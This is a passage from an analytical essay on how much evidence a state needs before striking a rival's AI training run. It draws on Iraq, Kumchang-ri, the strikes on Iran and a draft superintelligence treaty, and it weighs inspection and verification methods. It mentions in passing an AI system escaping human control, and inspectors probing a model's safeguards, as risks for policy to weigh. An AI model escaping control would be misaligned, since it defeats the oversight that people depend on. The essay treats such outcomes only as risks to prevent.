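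Another obstacle is the veto that the United States and China each hold in the Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane would allow a government to take its case to a coalition of democracies if the Council failed, but Beijing would hardly regard such a body as impartial. *Preventive War* (2010) summarises Whitley Kaufman's argument that the just war tradition permits war against a threat that is not yet imminent, but only with the Council's authorisation. His condition would in effect prohibit a strike on Chinese or American soil, because the target could veto the authorisation.

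Steven Lee objected to the proposal itself in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), and Buchanan and Keohane published a reply. A vote may improve a government's judgement and discourage lies, but a moral philosopher might still be uneasy because it cannot make innocent people inside the building guilty of anything.

### The ethics of a mistaken strike

Philosophers disagree about how to describe a sincere and careful mistake. Suppose a police officer shoots a man who is pointing a toy gun that looks real. Some say the officer was justified, because people can act only on the evidence they have. Others say he was merely excused. The man had done nothing to lose his right not to be shot, so the officer wronged him, though nobody should blame the officer. Jeff McMahan, a leading writer on the ethics of war, takes a similar view of soldiers who reasonably but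 wrongly believe that their cause is just. A stricter position holds that an attack is justified only if the facts justify it and the attacker has good evidence of those facts.

If Arland's mistaken strike is justified, Arland owes Belmark an explanation and perhaps some help with rebuilding. If the strike is only excused, Belmark has a right to compensation and would have been entitled to shoot down the aircraft. A careless attacker has neither a justification nor an excuse. The strike on al-Shifa is therefore hard to defend even as a reasonable mistake, because American officials had not identified the factory's owner.

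Who should bear the risk of error also matters. Arland's ministers would say their first duty is to their own citizens, who did not choose to live under the threat of a blackout. But the night staff at the data centre did not choose the risk either. By striking, Arland would kill them, whereas by holding back it would fail to prevent a harm that Belmark might cause. Most people think killing is harder to justify than failing to prevent a death. Suppose half of the 10 units lost in a strike fall on innocent people in Belmark, and Arland's ministers count those losses double. The break-even probability then rises from 20 to 30 percent, so the strike on the 20 percent run is no longer acceptable.

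Buchanan and Keohane offer an argument for acting at fairly low probabilities. They hold that force can be permissible against people who wrongfully impose a dire risk on others, even if the harm is not imminent. For example, a group that keeps a lethal virus in an unlocked shed has already wronged its neighbours, whether or not anyone falls ill. On this view, Arland need not show that Belmark will attack. But the argument applies only if the risk is imposed wrongfully. A firm that trains a coding assistant in the same way as a dozen competitors is not obviously wronging anyone, and if it is, firms in Arland that do the same are wronging people too.

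Belmark could remove much of the doubt by showing Arland its site, so a refusal might seem to forfeit the benefit of the doubt. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a state's power alone never justifies war against it. If the state has also behaved unjustly, he held, its neighbours may demand guarantees and may treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion. He defended acting on a reasonable presumption with the example of a stranger in a forest who aims a musket at someone, who does not have to wait for the shot to be sure of the stranger's intent.

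This is a fair rule when the secretive party can easily remove the doubt and has a duty to do so. Iraq had that duty under the ceasefire resolution and had lied about its weapons before, yet it turned out to have no stockpiles. Belmark has promised nobody access to its data centres, and it has an innocent reason to refuse, since inspectors might steal the firm's methods or identify targets for a strike. The people who would die in a strike usually have no say in the decision to conceal. At most, then, secrecy can justify Arland in giving Belmark less benefit of the doubt when it weighs the evidence, and in demanding access before taking any harsher step.

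### The evidence offered against Iran

Lawyers have recently applied these standards to attacks on Iran, where the physical evidence was unusually good. When Israel struck in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. An analysis in Just Security concluded that Israel had offered no evidence of an imminent attack, let alone a nuclear one. American agencies thought Iran had not decided to build nuclear weapons. The United States, which joined the strikes on 22 June, reported that it was defending Israel. Some lawyers defended the strikes on other grounds. Corn and Kittrie argued that Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel was not starting one, according to a rebuttal published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

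The American justification for the February 2026 attack changed within two months. In a letter to the Council on 10 March, the government argued that judgements of imminence had to take account of Iranian misconduct since 1979. Just Security answered that past attacks do not create a permanent right to use force. It also cited American evidence. Members of Congress who had seen the intelligence said it showed no imminent threat, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had said shortly before the war that Iran was not then enriching uranium. On 17 March the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Omani mediators had expected talks to resume the week after the bombing began.

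On 21 April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer defence, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces. He called the operation "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict". Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* notes that he no longer argued that an attack was imminent and denied any need to reassess whether force was necessary while a conflict continued. The article replies that the administration had itself declared the 2025 war over, and that lawyers use the idea of an armed conflict to decide which rules govern the fighting, not who was entitled to start it.

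More than 100 specialists in international law called the 2026 strikes a clear violation of the UN Charter in an open letter, reposted in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*. *Three independent justifications* defended the strikes as lawful and answered the critics on imminence. In Just Security, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen considered whether states might come to treat such strikes as "illegal but legitimate", or recognise a right of self-preservation against threats to a country's existence. They pointed to the mild or even supportive reactions of some Western governments, but Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States because they thought the war illegal. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejected Shany and Cohen's suggestion that the law should adapt.

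Inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium precisely, but most lawyers still found the legal case for attacking Iran inadequate, because a capability does little to prove that an attack is coming. The American government's final argument did not depend on any estimate of Iran's plans, just as its argument in 2003 did not depend on proving that Iraq had weapons. A government that wanted to bomb a Chinese data centre in peacetime would have no broken ceasefire or existing war to cite, so it would have to defend its intelligence estimate.

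### The evidence clause of a draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the standard of proof in advance, in a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states could take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, including a country outside the treaty, is conducting or imminently intends to conduct prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence. These actions range from sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try sanctions and appeal to the Security Council.

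The article does not define "credible" or give a probability. The attacker must publicly state its purpose, the activities and equipment it is targeting, and what would make it stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would review each action afterwards and could call for sanctions against a state that had acted without need. This resembles Buchanan and Keohane's review, but the reviewers would be the states most able to carry out a strike.

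Under the draft, a member that wants to send inspectors to a suspected site must offer "credible information" and get the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, but it can bomb the site without anyone's prior consent. Scher and colleagues hope that the Council would resolve disputes within days, quickly enough for members to wait, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Even so, a state that cannot get its inspection approved could still legally use force, while having no legal way to get better evidence.

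The draft would make the evidence easier to judge, because Arland would have to show that the run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP instead of showing what the Belmark model could do. For a campus of 100,000 chips, its analysts could show this with near-certainty. They might still have to show that the firm was aiming at superintelligence, depending on how the Council read the clause. The drafters justify the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Most of the runs it would forbid may therefore be harmless.

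Treaty members may agree not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but they cannot give up a non-member's rights, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict. The draft treaty cites Article 51 of the Charter as the basis for "pre-emptive" action, though most of the strikes would be preventive.

The table applies each standard to the 20 percent run. For the last row, suppose that Arland and Belmark have both joined the treaty.

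| Standard | What Arland must show | Result for the 20 percent run |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read literally | An armed attack has occurred | Fails at any probability |
| *Caroline* | An attack is about to happen and nothing else will stop it | Fails, since Arland can still negotiate |
| 2002 US doctrine | A grave threat, even if the time and place are unknown | Could pass, as there is no minimum probability |
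| ICJ judgments | "Sufficient" or "conclusive" evidence of an attack | Fails, since the run is probably harmless |
| Waxman | Reasonable grounds to believe in both capability and hostile intent | Fails for lack of intent |
| Buchanan and Keohane | A case that persuades other states, with penalties for error | Probably fails, and a strike would have a four in five chance of incurring a penalty |
| Scher and colleagues | "Credible evidence" of a prohibited run aimed at superintelligence | Passes on size, unclear on aim |

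The 20 percent is also the chance that the model will be dangerous, not the chance that Belmark will attack. If there were a one in ten chance that Belmark's government would use a dangerous model against Arland, the probability of an attack would be 2 percent. Arland's lawyers could reply that the risk is itself the injury, and that they can prove beyond reasonable doubt that a 20 percent risk exists. This is their best legal argument, and it would let a state act on an honest estimate without pretending to be certain. But Belmark could make the same argument about any similar run in Arland, which would then entitle each country to bomb the other.

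## What inspection and disclosure can settle

Arland could ask Belmark to let its experts inspect the campus before anyone discusses bombing it. That helps only if the inspectors can answer Arland's question and Arland's government accepts the answer. The United States accepted inspectors' findings about a suspected nuclear site in North Korea in 1999 but rejected inspectors' findings about Iraq in 2003.

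### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant in caverns at Kumchang-ri, about 50 miles from its known reactor at Yongbyon. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, so a hidden plant would have broken the deal. *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, records some of the claims. South Korean reports described high-tension wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard and an excavation big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. An opposition politician in Seoul said the plant would start up in 2002 or 2003.

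North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, North Korea dropped this demand and received help with growing potatoes, while Washington continued to send food aid that it called purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* puts the food that followed at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

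Fourteen Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. According to the State Department's statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed the tunnels repeatedly at their own pace. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded that the caverns were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, although North Korea could adapt them with substantial work. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels still empty a year later.

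The Clinton administration acted on the result immediately. It had made the inspection a condition of better relations, and its envoy, William Perry, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the team left. Sceptics pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit, and suggested that North Korea had removed the evidence. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction had not reached the stage for installing nuclear equipment. The bare rock supported his account, since a reactor is hard to remove without leaving traces.

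The inspectors were right about Kumchang-ri, but they had examined only one site, and many in Congress were worried about the whole country. That October, a report to the Speaker of the House found that the threat from North Korea had grown since 1994 (U.S. Congress, 1999). The wider worry was justified, because North Korea was secretly acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan for a programme elsewhere. The Agreed Framework collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

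### The inspections in Iraq, 2002–03

Iraq let inspectors return on 27 November 2002, under threat of invasion. UNMOVIC, a United Nations body led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. UNMOVIC visited 411 sites in less than four months, and the IAEA had visited 141 by 7 March 2003.

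The nuclear inspectors in Iraq obtained the design documents, purchase records and committee minutes for the aluminium tubes that American analysts had taken for centrifuge parts. ElBaradei explained the tubes' odd specifications in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, his statement to the Security Council on 7 March. Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets before 1987, had little success in copying them, and changed the tolerances each time a new committee reviewed the project. He concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The inspectors' evidence removed the main support for the CIA's nuclear judgement less than two weeks before the invasion.

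Blix could settle less in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), given at the same meeting. He reported that his inspectors had found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment but no mobile weapons laboratories, and that ground-penetrating radar had revealed no underground factories. But he could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed all its old anthrax in 1991. Even if inspectors could measure how much Iraq had dumped, they would still have to establish how much it had made. Only 10 of the 38 people his staff had asked for private interviews had agreed on his terms.

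Both men wanted more time. ElBaradei had said in January that he could give credible assurance about the nuclear programme within a few months, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), and Blix now thought his remaining tasks would take months. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. British agencies had given UNMOVIC leads on 19 sites. The inspectors examined nine, at least in part, and at two of them found material relevant to banned weapons, namely missile engines and nuclear documents from 1991. Only one source's reports matched what they found. Nobody in London formally re-examined the intelligence as the results came in.

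Colin Powell set both men's findings aside in his reply, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). He said the question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, and that more inspectors or more time would not answer it. He called what he had heard "a catalogue of non-cooperation" and recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Dick Cheney used the same argument on television on 16 March, when he said that ElBaradei "frankly, is wrong", as quoted in Media Matters' *NBC's O'Donnell allowed Cheney to mislead on CIA Iraq intelligence “breakdown”* (2006). The inspectors left the next day, still without evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began within days.

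The 1991 precedent was a fair reason for caution. But before the Gulf War the IAEA had mostly checked what Iraq declared, whereas in 2003 inspectors could arrive unannounced anywhere in the country. On the tubes, Powell cited experts in an unnamed European country who thought the tolerances were too fine for unguided rockets, but the committee minutes explained why they were so fine. He had also made the issue one of Saddam Hussein's intent, which inspectors could not determine by finding buildings empty.

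In 1999 the United States asked a narrower question, its own experts answered it, and the answer allowed the administration to continue a policy it wanted to save. In 2003 a UN team provided the answer, and accepting it would have meant calling off an invasion when the troops were already in place. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that Belmark should get Arland to write down, before any visit, which findings would end the threat.

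### What inspectors could establish about a training run

Two studies examine how states could check each other's AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) rates dozens of methods for feasibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and divides the task in two. Inspectors must check that a state has truthfully described the computing it declares and that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. The table combines the main methods from both studies.

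| Method | When states could use it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Now | Size, at declared sites |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Almost now, with unknown effectiveness | Size, purpose, and whatever staff know of danger |
| Limits on the data leaving each group of chips | Fairly soon, with small changes to existing equipment | Size |
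| Devices that record traffic between chips | One version perhaps within two years | Size and part of purpose |
| Re-running samples of declared work | After years of research, at a data centre both sides trust | Size and part of purpose |
| Chips that prove their own location | Once manufacturers can build more secure chips | Size |
| Sealed tests of a model | Simple versions soon, but not yet safe against a determined state | Danger, if the tests are good |

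The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. Once inspectors have counted a site's chips, they know the maximum amount of computing it could do in a given time, which removes most of the doubt left by satellite images and sales records. To show that it stayed under a limit, the owner also has to keep a register of every job the chips ran, and inspectors re-run a sample to see whether they get the same results.

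A strict limit requires much better inspection than a loose one. Belmark's first campus, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. Arland's limit is 2 × 10²⁶, so Belmark has to prove only that about 36 percent of this capacity was used for something other than the training run. Half the chips serve customers, so the records of that work would be enough even if inspectors rejected a quarter of them. Under the proposed treaty ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, Belmark would have to account for 99.7 percent of the capacity.

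Data limits avoid most of this paperwork. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking, say, 128 chips closely together while restricting the data that can leave the group. The group could still answer customers, since a long written answer takes up only a few kilobytes, but it would struggle to join other groups in training a trillion-parameter model, because the chips must exchange roughly a terabyte each time they combine their results. Inspectors could enforce the restriction without seeing any code. The restriction becomes less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication between sites.

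These measures do not find chips that the owner has not declared. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory, which they expect to work better than searching for hidden buildings. But hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already in China, and an inspection system that started tomorrow would have to find them first. As with Kumchang-ri, an honest inspection of one campus would give Arland no information about another.

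The purpose of a training run is harder to verify. Baker and colleagues describe ways to confirm which code and data went into a model without letting inspectors copy them. With these methods, Arland could confirm, for instance, that a developer had removed cyberattack material from its training data. Such checks would expose a crude lie about a run, but they would not reveal what Belmark's army might do with the finished model, which a few people could adapt in a different building.

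The people who work on a run are the best source on its purpose. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as simple and well tested, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Insiders may also be misinformed, as Iraq's generals were despite their loyalty. If nobody had told an engineer at the Belmark firm that the defence ministry was interested in the model, she might honestly tell inspectors that it was not.

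Arland could instead monitor what the model does after training. If Belmark agreed to keep the parameters inside one secured data centre, inspectors could watch that building and see who used the model. They would no longer need to know anyone's plans. The arrangement would fail if a single copy got out.

Danger is the least covered of the three. Scher and Thiergart explain how two rivals could run a test together. Modern chips can create a sealed area of memory that runs only code approved by both sides, so the tester never sees the parameters and the owner never sees the test questions. Matching digital fingerprints would show that the tested model was the one in use. These steps prove that a particular model earned a particular score, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is too young for the score to settle many important questions. Baker and colleagues leave open whether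 a model that passes a given test, or stays under a given amount of compute, is safe.

A weak test can still change a decision. Suppose Arland puts the chance of danger at 20 percent, harmless models always pass, and the test catches only half of the dangerous ones. A pass lowers the probability to 11 percent, well under the 20 percent at which a strike breaks even. But if Arland fears a loss ten times as large, a strike breaks even at 2 percent, and a pass would lower the probability below that only if the test caught more than about 92 percent of dangerous models. Nobody can currently show that a test is that good, because nobody knows how many dangerous abilities existing tests miss. The developer also can't run the final version until training is over.

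### Why an innocent state might refuse

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit weapons because the inspections needed to deter cheating can also show a rival what to bomb. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the rarity, since states could agree to more inspections. In their model, a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing of value beyond whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

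Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Belmark would gain 30 by secretly training a dangerous model and lose 100 if caught, so inspections must give Arland more than a 30 percent chance of catching it. Arland would gain 60 by crippling Belmark's AI industry but lose 40 by attacking, whether or not the strike worked, so it is tempted to attack once a strike has more than a two-thirds chance of working. Without inspections, that chance is 50 percent. If inspections that caught every violation would raise it to 90 percent, and weaker ones would raise it in proportion to their chance of detection, both sides could accept any chance of detection between 30 and about 42 percent. If perfect inspections would make a strike certain to work, the upper limit falls to 33 percent. If Belmark's secrets were slightly more exposed than that, no level of inspection would suit both sides.

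Inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces for weapons also risked exposing him to attack. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office that had concealed his weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors mainly to protect his life. They reject the better-known view that he was bluffing to deter Iran, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

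Coe and Vaynman go too far when they also claim that, without this conflict between openness and safety, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. In March 2003 inspectors had better access than ever before, and the United States invaded anyway. They could answer that Iraq's cooperation was recent, reluctant and dependent on the army at its border, and that only permanent inspections would have been convincing. Permanent inspections might have convinced some officials, but Powell's reply to the inspectors suggests that others would not have been satisfied.

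The negotiations over medium-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show how states can limit what inspectors learn. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not let Soviet inspectors into their own factories on those terms. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors monitored a single missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The sealed test of a model uses a similar idea. Its weak point is the hardware, because many data centres use American equipment and Beijing has reason to fear a hidden back door.

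In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss one under construction. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a battleship and as easy to convert as an aircraft factory. Rivals might therefore agree on a high ceiling for the size of runs and monitor it mostly from outside, but they would find it much harder to agree on what the runs were for. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) stress in *Dual Use Deception* that states also do not want to give up valuable civilian uses, and most uses of AI are civilian.

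Inspection conflicts most with secrecy when the question is how dangerous a model is. An inspector who counts chips learns about the building and its power supply. To find out what a model can do, an inspector has to run it with tools, try to get around its safeguards and perhaps read the developer's private logs. A thief with the same access would have the model. Arland would also reveal sensitive information, since a realistic test of attacks on its power grid would show Belmark where the grid is weak. The access that Belmark could most easily grant would show the size of the training run, which Arland can already partly determine for itself.

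Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate would help if both sides trusted it, though the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq makes such trust harder to earn. They also note that false alarms, which their main model leaves out, make any deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies might be punished anyway.

### Reassurance and resilience

If Arland can't find out enough, Belmark could try to make the missing facts matter less. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this idea to the United States. China might attack American AI projects because it fears that a superintelligent America would "trample" it, meaning destroy it as an independent state. They propose that Washington show it would not trample China even if it could. It could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, write the same rule into the instructions that govern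 its AI systems, and change who decides how the military uses those systems. More speculatively, it could help rivals build defences that would make trampling impossible.

They acknowledge several difficulties. A promise works if breaking it would do a government more harm than good, but the gain from dominating the world could exceed almost any penalty that a government can impose on itself today. Even a sincere president cannot guarantee what the next one will do. Government promises may also not cover private companies, and the distinction between government and company might not reassure anyone. One study they cite found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power.

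Doubts about AI that make a threat against a training run unconvincing also make it easier to reassure a rival. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give anyone dominance, a 50 percent chance that America would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that America would then use it against China. The combined risk is 15 percent. If they would attack at anything above 10 percent, Washington needs only to lower their estimate that it would use AI against them from 60 to 40 percent. If they were certain that AI could give dominance and that America would get it first, Washington would have to lower that estimate to 10 percent. But even perfect restraint would not calm a rival whose main fear is that the developer will lose control of its own system.

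A state can also prepare to withstand whatever its rival builds. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Submarines, for example, made a surprise attack unattractive because enough missiles would survive to retaliate, and neither side had to know whether the other was planning one.

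This approach needs much less certainty than force does. Suppose Arland can spend 5 to harden its power grid and cut the loss from a dangerous model from 100 to 40. The spending is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for the air strike. If the Belmark model is harmless, Arland has wasted some money but killed nobody. The stronger grid would also help protect against the next model, a criminal who stole this one, and an accident with one of Arland's own.

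Arland has to guess which harms to prepare for, and an untested model may be capable of others. Some of Arland's preparations could also alarm Belmark, because a system that stops AI-guided missiles would make it safer for Arland to launch its own. Hardening would not help against a weapon that could disable Arland's nuclear forces in a single strike, or against an AI system that escaped human control. If Arland's ministers think those are real possibilities, they still need to know what Belmark is training.
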